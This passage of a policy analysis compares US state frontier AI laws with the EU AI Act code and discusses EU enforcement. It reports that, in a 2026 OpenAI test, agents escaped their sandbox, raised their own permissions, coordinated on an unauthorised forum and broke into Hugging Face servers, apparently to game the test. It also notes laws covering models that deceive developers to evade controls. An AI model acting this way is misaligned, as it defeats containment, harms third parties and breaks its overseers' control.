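AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk in almost identical words and list the same ten topics for a developer's safety framework, in the same order. This overlap makes it obvious that the states borrowed from one another, and it provides a comparison for judging whether any of them also borrowed from the EU's text.

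### The state laws beside the code

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10^25, and the Commission can designate others |
| Company size | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | No revenue threshold |
| Safety framework | Developer publishes it, with redactions | Same, in more detail | As in California, from 2028 | Developer sends it to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if necessary |
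| First incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal use | Risk summaries, normally every three months | Same | Same | Covered if a European product depends on the model, otherwise uncertain |
| Outside checks | Developer discloses how far it used them | Same | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Independent model evaluations, with exceptions |
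| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous internal channel | No provision | Close to California's | Mostly relies on the EU directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall in the EU's upper tier but outside all three state laws. Above 10^26, the state laws also distinguish developers by revenue. A start-up with $300 million in annual revenue would have to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents in California, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. The civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so the start-up's duties are harder to enforce.

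The state laws also cover fewer kinds of harm. They count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Harmful manipulation, one of the code's four named risks, isn't on the list.

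The American laws mainly require a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), points out that the promises in the framework are legally binding, since California can fine a developer for breaking them. But the developer chooses most of what it promises. For instance, it must describe how it secures unreleased model weights and can choose the level of security, whereas the EU code sets a minimum.

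Neither the code nor the state laws are consistently stricter on incident deadlines. If a model's escape from control causes a death, the developer has 72 hours to report it in New York, 10 days under the code and 15 days in California. All three states also require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But if someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the state laws generally require no report, while the code requires one within five days. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission's guidelines and the code stretch the Act's definition of a serious incident to cover such breaches, and that neither document is binding.

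The state laws cover one kind of event even if it harms nobody. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

American law is also clearer about models that a company uses only internally. The EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market, which leaves the status of internal models uncertain. California's SB 53 applies once a developer starts training a frontier model. The developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including a model circumventing oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, even if it never releases the model.

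Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and published what the law requires, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The code's external evaluators test the model itself, and could find it dangerous even if the developer had followed its framework.

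The Illinois whistleblower rules require an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already contains all of these, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as going beyond California. Both laws protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, which makes them more useful to a safety researcher in San Francisco than the EU directive, whose protections Kodama and Chen describe as applying to contracts under EU law.

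The EU can fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, or 3 percent of that revenue, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations.

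### Signs of European influence

Europe could have influenced parts of SB 53, since legislators were still amending it in September 2025, two months after the final code appeared. The timing leaves much less room for European influence on the law's central idea, because SB 1047 had already combined a published safety protocol with duties to assess and reduce risks, and Newsom vetoed that bill two months before the first draft of the code. The AI Act was law by then, but its duties on systemic-risk models did not include publishing a safety framework.

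The content of California's SB 53 also suggests that it was not modeled on EU rules. Its compute threshold matches President Biden's 2023 executive order, not the AI Act. It leaves out manipulation and fundamental rights, whose inclusion would have suggested European origin, and its rules on internal use are more explicit than the EU's. The features it shares with the code, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights, were already common in developers' own frameworks. The other two laws repeat long passages of SB 53, but SB 53 repeats none from the code.

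SB 53 opens with sixteen findings on why the legislature acted, and none mentions the EU. One states that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough. New York's findings include nearly the same sentence. In another finding, California's legislature credits the governor's expert group with "sound principles". According to CSIS, the group's June 2025 report emphasised transparency and proposed that independent experts test models. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists three sponsors, all American advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

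The clearest evidence of European influence comes from proposals to accept compliance with EU rules in place of compliance with state rules. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the code or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. An Illinois state senator introduced a bill with a similar approach in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect developers from liability for disasters they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a report on the model. A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, which provides for codes of practice.

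The Illinois bill offered meeting the EU's requirements as one of several ways to earn a liability shield. If enacted, that clause would directly give a European rule legal consequences in Illinois. SB 315, which Illinois enacted five months later, has no such clause. It lets developers comply through an equivalent federal rule, as California and New York do for incident reports, but none of the three states accepts the EU's rules as equivalent.

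### Copying, a common source or the same worries

Copying from Brussels therefore explains little of the American laws' text, and a common source, the companies' frameworks, explains much more. METR traces those frameworks back to 2023, and both the code's drafters and the American legislators could draw on them. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) documented the overlap between industry practice and the code in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, and the legislators acknowledged a similar overlap in one of SB 53's findings.

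Companies also took part in the lawmaking. While states were debating their bills, Anthropic published a proposal for transparency rules that CSIS says was meant to inform the debates. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and others about who could be an auditor, what the audit should cover and how to protect confidential information.

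Company influence is only a partial explanation, though. Anthropic's proposal had no provision on securing models, according to CSIS, but all three state laws do. Companies also don't usually ask for fines or whistleblower lawsuits against themselves. For these provisions, it is more plausible that legislators on both sides of the Atlantic faced the same problem and used familiar regulatory tools.

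The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline, for example, has an American precedent. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the act, has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017. The GDPR sets the same deadline for telling a regulator about a data breach, but the code, which is the European text on frontier models, has no 72-hour deadline.

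CSIS calls the process a "complex coevolution" between governments and companies. It finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while those closer to industry practice became law. In 2025, for instance, Californian legislators added an outside audit to SB 53 in July and removed it before the final vote. If what can pass depends largely on industry practice, the EU could still influence American law indirectly by changing that practice first. Several large developers had agreed to the code weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so they may have had less reason to fight a law with similar requirements. But the framework SB 53 requires includes little that leading developers weren't already doing before they signed the code.

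### When a developer has to follow both

Where Californian law already requires a practice, EU rules have no de facto effect on it. But the overlap can give a firm less reason to leave the European market, because it lowers the added cost of complying with EU rules. If those rules require tests costing €5 million, and the firm has already promised in its Californian framework to run €4 million worth of the same tests, complying in Europe costs it only another €1 million.

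It is harder to say which document shapes a developer's conduct worldwide. The Californian framework is public, so employees, journalists and competitors can compare it with what the company does. It also covers the company's frontier models wherever its customers live. The Model Report to the AI Office is far more detailed, and officials there can ask questions and order changes. But few outsiders would notice if the company treated models for other markets differently.

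European and Californian law can reinforce each other. Suppose Larkfield, the invented Canadian developer, opens a laboratory in San Francisco and becomes large enough for SB 53 to apply in full. The AI Office reads its Model Report and finds its tests for biological risks too easy, so Larkfield designs harder ones and adds them to its public framework. A year later it wants to skip those tests for a model it will sell only in Canada. The EU's duties don't cover that model, but Larkfield's public framework does, and SB 53 requires Larkfield to follow it.

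However, Larkfield would have a good reason to leave the tests out of its public framework. It has to run them for Europe anyway, and because California enforces whatever a developer writes down, promising them there too would only expose it to another penalty. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise keeping European commitments in a separate document or limiting them to European products. OpenAI's document for regulators partly fits this pattern, since it covers both laws but limits some promises to models under the AI Act.

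### Whether California now sets the standard

There is a strong case that California, rather than Europe, is setting the American standard for frontier AI. Its law, SB 53, took effect seven months before the Commission could enforce its own rules on general-purpose models. Two large states have adopted most of SB 53's text, and CSIS reports that the main elements of the state laws have inspired a possible federal bill. SB 53 required companies to have a public framework ready by January 2026, whether or not they sold anything in Europe. It also binds Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

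The reply is that a laxer law doesn't determine how a company behaves when a stricter one also applies. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models than any of the state laws and address more kinds of risk and harm. The EU also has larger fines and much more specific testing requirements. A developer that satisfies the code has already done most of what SB 53 requires, but complying with SB 53 alone may commit a developer to very little. In July 2025, CSET suggested that the code's safety chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, might indicate the norms that would shape expectations worldwide.

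Neither argument settles the matter, because which jurisdiction is stricter depends on the duty. Europe is stricter on testing, California on publication and internal use, New York on most incident reports, and Illinois will be on audits from 2028. Bradford anticipated this when she wrote that a firm unable to separate its markets may follow a combination of rules stricter than any single one. The case that California is the binding influence is now stronger than the EU's for the basic practice of having a public safety framework. The EU's case is stronger for the depth of testing before release, but only if the AI Office uses its powers and developers don't confine the results to Europe.

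The EU could also have more influence later. SB 53 requires developers to describe in a framework how they incorporate international standards. A Californian agency must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and it must take international thresholds into account. If European testing methods became international standards, developers would have to address them in California too. However, the agency must align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes, and European law has no such priority.

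### The White House accord

The federal government has offered a different model. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord's lack of legal force with the EU's fines.

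It extended the administration's existing approach to testing. In June a federal order created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS.

The accord's contents are fairly similar to those of the laws. Illinois requires an outside auditor, and the code suggests a board committee as one way to oversee systemic risk. But the Illinois attorney general can sue a developer that skips its audit, and the Commission can fine one that breaches the AI Act, while the accord gives no one comparable powers. The lack of enforcement powers makes the accord attractive to companies, and potentially to foreign governments that want some assurance about frontier models without writing a law or building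 a regulator.

Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but not the code, while Amazon and Microsoft signed the code but not the accord. A board committee or an outside audit usually covers a whole company, so the accord could change practice worldwide if its signatories take it seriously. If Meta set up a board committee on AI risk in 2027, the code would be a poor explanation, even though it suggests something similar, because Meta rejected the code and signed the accord.

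## How much pressure Europe can apply

A company that breaks the White House accord risks little beyond its reputation, but one that breaks the AI Act can be fined and, as a last resort, barred from the European market. How much those penalties influence a developer's plans depends on how much it earns in Europe and how likely it thinks the Commission is to impose them.

### What Europe is worth to a developer

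The most quoted market figures measure how much Europeans depend on American developers. Nagrath (2026) collects several in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese chatbots receive 0.03 percent. In Germany, more than 76 percent of companies that use AI rely on American models, while 2 percent rely on DeepSeek and 1 percent on Alibaba's Qwen.

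A developer deciding whether to stay in Europe cares more about Europe's share of its own business. The Digital Services Act makes large online services publish their number of EU users. OpenAI reported about 120 million a month for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put ChatGPT's worldwide users at 800 million a week. Dividing the first number by the second gives 15 percent, but this is only a rough guide because the European figure leaves out people who never used search and includes people who used it only once in a month.

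The EU's share of a developer's users can also differ from its share of the developer's revenue. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its money from businesses that pay by use. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. If 10 percent of that came from the EU, Anthropic earned about $1.6 billion there, and at 20 percent, about $3.3 billion. These percentages are assumptions, but even at the lower one, leaving the EU would cost Anthropic a lot of revenue.

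Anthropic would also struggle to cut its costs to match. It has promised six partners more than $500 billion for computing over about a decade, and it must pay for much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. While computing power is scarce, it could serve other customers with the capacity Europeans had been using and lose much less than $1.6 billion. If demand slackened, it would still have to pay for capacity that no customers were using. For now the company is expanding in Europe, where Milan is its sixth office. In October 2026 it also applied to list its shares on Nasdaq (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and investors would not welcome the loss of a large market.

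Europe's dependence on American models makes some of its threats less credible than others. The Commission could hardly remove every American model from the European market, because businesses there would have few replacements. Removing a single model is more realistic, because its customers could switch to another American developer. This would also worry the model's developer, because its closest competitors would gain the customers it lost. A fine is even easier to threaten, because European customers would keep the model.

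### From a request for information to a fine

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which the AI Office exercises day to day.

1. *Request information.* Under Article 91 the Commission can ask a provider for documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Refusing to answer is punishable in itself, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out.

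2. *Evaluate the model.* If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code.

3. *Order changes.* Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring a provider to reduce a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

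4. *Impose a fine.* Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent. A provider can also be liable for refusing to give information, open its model to evaluation or carry out an order.

The Commission doesn't always have to use these powers in order. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a training-data summary, so the Commission could penalise a missing one without testing anything. To show that a developer tested its model badly, the Commission will usually need its own evaluation and people able to run it. Missing paperwork is the easiest breach to prove, but developers can keep most of the paperwork in Europe. This is a problem for the Brussels effect, because the better testing that would benefit customers everywhere is much harder to check.

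An Italian case under the GDPR gives some idea of how a developer reacts to losing a market. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with an age check for Italians and a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data for training. That same week, OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept new conversations out of training. The order clearly led to the changes in Italy and the rest of Europe, but OpenAI denied that it had prompted the worldwide change.

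### What a fine could cost

The maximum fine depends on the company's revenue in the previous year. If the Commission had fined Anthropic in 2026, the limit would have been based on its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. A fine in 2027 would be based on its 2026 revenue, which is likely to be far higher. The table applies the 3 percent limit to revenue from both years, without predicting actual fines. It assumes that Anthropic earned as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first. The table also includes Microsoft, using the revenue Nagrath gives for the 2025 fiscal year.

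| Company and year | Worldwide revenue | Maximum fine at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $138 million |
| Anthropic, 2026 (assumed) | $32.58 billion | $977 million |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | $281.7 billion | $8.45 billion |

A year's delay would therefore multiply Anthropic's maximum fine by about seven. A company growing this fast faces a larger maximum fine each year the case stays open, although slow enforcement usually helps the company under scrutiny.

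Microsoft's maximum fine is large for a different reason, which is that the Act counts revenue from products that have nothing to do with AI. Nagrath objects to this. In early 2025 Microsoft projected $13 billion a year from its AI business, less than 5 percent of its total revenue, and only part of that $13 billion came from models. The maximum fine would equal almost two thirds of the AI revenue. Nagrath is right about the mismatch, though it also prevents a very large company from treating the fine as a minor cost of one product. The limit for breaches of the model duties is 3 percent of turnover. The 7 percent ceiling that Nagrath also quotes applies to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.

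A first offence would not necessarily attract the maximum fine. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million two years after opening the case. If AI cases take as long, a case that opens in early 2027 would end in early 2029. By then, developers will have replaced the models in question several times.

### What the AI Office has done so far

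The Commission has started with requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler's company represents model providers in the EU and was better placed to know. He describes the AI Office's approach before the requests as very cooperative.

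Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training-data summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright law and supply the missing summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had no summaries. It is unclear whether those three received the second set of requests, because the Commission didn't name the recipients and companies already in talks were excluded.

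On 9 October the Commission consulted its scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts, about the summer's escapes by AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves. Days later, IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额* reported that the AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary explanations insufficient and had formally asked for more.

Several outlets called this an investigation, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen was more careful. On a visit to Lisbon in November, she told Portuguese journalists that the first actions are always information requests and that opening investigations is "also possible", according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had all answered the August requests, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic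 sobre ataques*, and the AI Office was analysing the replies.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that the two companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. If so, larger fines for late reports would only partly solve the problem, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The AI Office would have to push developers to monitor their own tests more closely, which would change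 how laboratories work everywhere.

By early December the Commission had announced no finding that either company had broken the Act, and no fine.

### A small office with uncertain access

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A New York Times report summarised by Uuk put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in late September. The AI Office as a whole has around 125 staff. It was adding 38 people at the end of July, the Associated Press reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (KIRO 7).

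Those 36 or 40 people have to read Model Reports and incident reports from every developer of systemic-risk models, judge whether the tests in them were good enough, and run tests of their own. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has far too few staff. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and it doesn't need to evaluate every model to make developers cautious. But each serious case would occupy a large part of the unit for months.

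The AI Office has also opened channels that could bring it evidence without using many staff. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. For example, an engineer could save the office weeks of work by reporting that a developer skipped a test.

EU staff need access to a model to test it. La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the US government restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos outside America, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of talks before it could test the model. An EU official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again.

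The Mythos case exposes a weakness in Bradford's theory as well as in the AI Office. She assumed that foreign firms decide whether to enter the European market, so Europe can set conditions for entry. If the US government decides which models may be exported, European conditions have little influence on that decision, and a threat to exclude the model has none. So far this applies only to the most sensitive models, but the Act's upper tier is meant to control the risks of those same models.

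### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known incident of summer 2026 also tested how much the Act covers. In July, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from real targets. Agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, gave themselves wider permissions and moved through OpenAI's test network. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

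About 700 agents took part, exchanging messages on an unauthorised forum. Early reports described the attack as an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's answers. METR, which later examined the agents' behaviour, thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

The New York Times called the case a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally excludes testing before a model's release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, went further and argued that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

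The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the Act against any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Another official drew the line slightly differently in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules to testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face.

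Both statements treat a model's effect on the EU market as decisive. But the Act's duties depend on placing a model on that market, and an agent that breaks into a server isn't supplying anything to anyone. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and a court might well prefer their reading to the Commission's.

The Commission may have an easier argument for some of the models. The exclusion covers testing before a model is on the market, so it would not protect a developer testing a model it already sold in Europe. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship, and one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was Opus 4.7. If Europeans could already use these models, their developers had to secure them and report serious incidents, wherever the test took place. The argument is much weaker for an unreleased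 model.

The outcome matters outside Europe because a laboratory in San Francisco can't keep its agents off the internet for Europe alone during a test. If the Commission can enforce the Act after an escape, developers will have to consider European fines when they design sandboxes, which would benefit everyone with a server. If it can't, European law won't cover containment, one of the safety practices hardest to limit to one region, until the model is released.

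### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to 2 August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

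The package did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to fine their providers. Models already on the market before those duties began have until August 2027 to comply, but the original Act already allowed that extra time.

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. The Office is now solely responsible for AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, with some exceptions, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines. It can therefore examine both ChatGPT and the model behind it, whereas a national authority might otherwise have handled the chatbot. The Legal 500 lists new powers to carry out inspections and impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies.

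Frontier developers still gained something from the delay. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected some of the pressure on developers to come from customers that build high-risk products and need information about the model inside. The Omnibus specifies what information, technical access and help some of these customers can demand. But customers have less reason to ask before their own duties begin, which for most is now December 2027.

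The delay may also have weakened the Commission's credibility. A developer that saw the EU postpone one set of rules under pressure over competitiveness could reasonably wonder whether it would postpone the duties for general-purpose models too. Legislators tried to limit hopes of further delay by setting fixed dates for the high-risk rules, so that those rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

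### Objections from Washington

President Trump has objected more to European technology rules in general than to the duties on models. In August 2025 he threatened countries that have digital taxes or laws on digital services and markets with "substantial" new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. That December the US trade representative's office named Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, among the European companies that could face restrictions in America if the EU didn't change course. After the EU fined X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the DSA, from entering the United States.

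The threat over chips is particularly relevant to AI because Europe needs American processors to train its own models. A trade dispute could slow the European companies that might reduce its dependence on American developers.

These threats have not stopped the Commission from acting. It fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case in September 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's tariff threat, and fined X that December. In the last week of July 2026, as its AI enforcement powers were about to begin, it imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies, according to the Associated Press. But Google and X had been under investigation for years. Outsiders have a harder time telling whether American pressure discourages the Commission from opening new cases, because they can't see the cases it decides not to open.

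Nagrath makes the American objection on economic grounds. Of 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the 10^25 threshold, 7 are American and 1 is European. American companies therefore bear most of the cost of the Act's strictest duties. Chinese companies sell so little in Europe that they can instead spend their money on research and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. She wants the EU to simplify its rules and cooperate more closely with Washington.

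The figures show that American developers have most of the business and therefore most of the duties, which isn't evidence of discrimination. Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI for a comparable model, and Chinese companies were among those that received the August requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

But her point about competition outside Europe is a real difficulty for the Brussels effect. A developer with few European customers can ignore the rules without losing much business. If its models improve, customers in Brazil or Indonesia will have an alternative to any American model that European safeguards have made slower or more restrictive. American developers would then lose more by applying those safeguards worldwide, so they would have a stronger reason to confine them to Europe.

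### Calls for full enforcement

European critics mostly want the Commission to do more. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The November open letter supporting Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board also dealt with enforcement. Three AI policy and safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it, and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them.

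They urged the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties rely on what developers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Such checks would address the problem of proof better than higher fines, because a developer that expects the AI Office to repeat one of its tests has a reason to run all of them properly.

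The Commission put much of its effort into diplomacy. Von der Leyen proposed talks with the leading laboratories about pacing AI development. After the November elections, the Commission renewed its push for a global agreement, partly in the hope that the results had weakened Trump. But Congress can't make him sign an agreement, and he still controls most US trade policy.

On 1 December several EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports. Hungary had already proposed requiring outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, which also notes that Europe has very few such laboratories. An agreement that included the United States could put evaluators where the models are developed. Without one, the EU would have to rely on market access again, by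 making the evaluators' presence a condition for selling in Europe.

### Whether weak enforcement removes the incentive

Suppose better sandboxes and harder tests would cost Anthropic $50 million, and that it would pay for them only to avoid a larger expected fine. If the maximum fine were $138 million, Anthropic would comply only if the chance of receiving it exceeded 36 percent. If the maximum were $977 million, a chance of just over 5 percent would be enough. But if the Commission usually imposed only a tenth of that larger maximum, the chance of a fine would have to be about 51 percent. At present, a developer could reasonably put the chance of any fine in the next year well below that.

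But developers plan more than a year ahead. A developer designing a model now may sell it in 2027 and 2028, so it has to guess how strict the AI Office will be then. Changing a trained model or a company-wide testing process at short notice is expensive, so developers have a reason to prepare early. The August requests also had some effect without a fine, since every company answered. For a developer with a large European business, weak enforcement in the first months therefore seems more likely to slow compliance than to remove the incentive for it.

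Europe's pressure depends on developers continuing to believe that stronger enforcement will come. A first evaluation or a modest fine would support that belief more than another round of questions. If the EU does nothing but send letters through 2027, developers will have good reason to plan for regulators who ask questions and accept the answers. They would probably keep the tests they already run for their own purposes or for California, and drop or never start the more demanding ones that only Europe requires. Those more demanding tests are where the EU could make the most difference to users elsewhere.

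Stronger enforcement might not help much either with companies that have little to lose in Europe. A Chinese developer with a tiny share of the European market could withdraw its service and leave its published weights online. Even the maximum fine would be hard to collect from a company with no assets in the EU.
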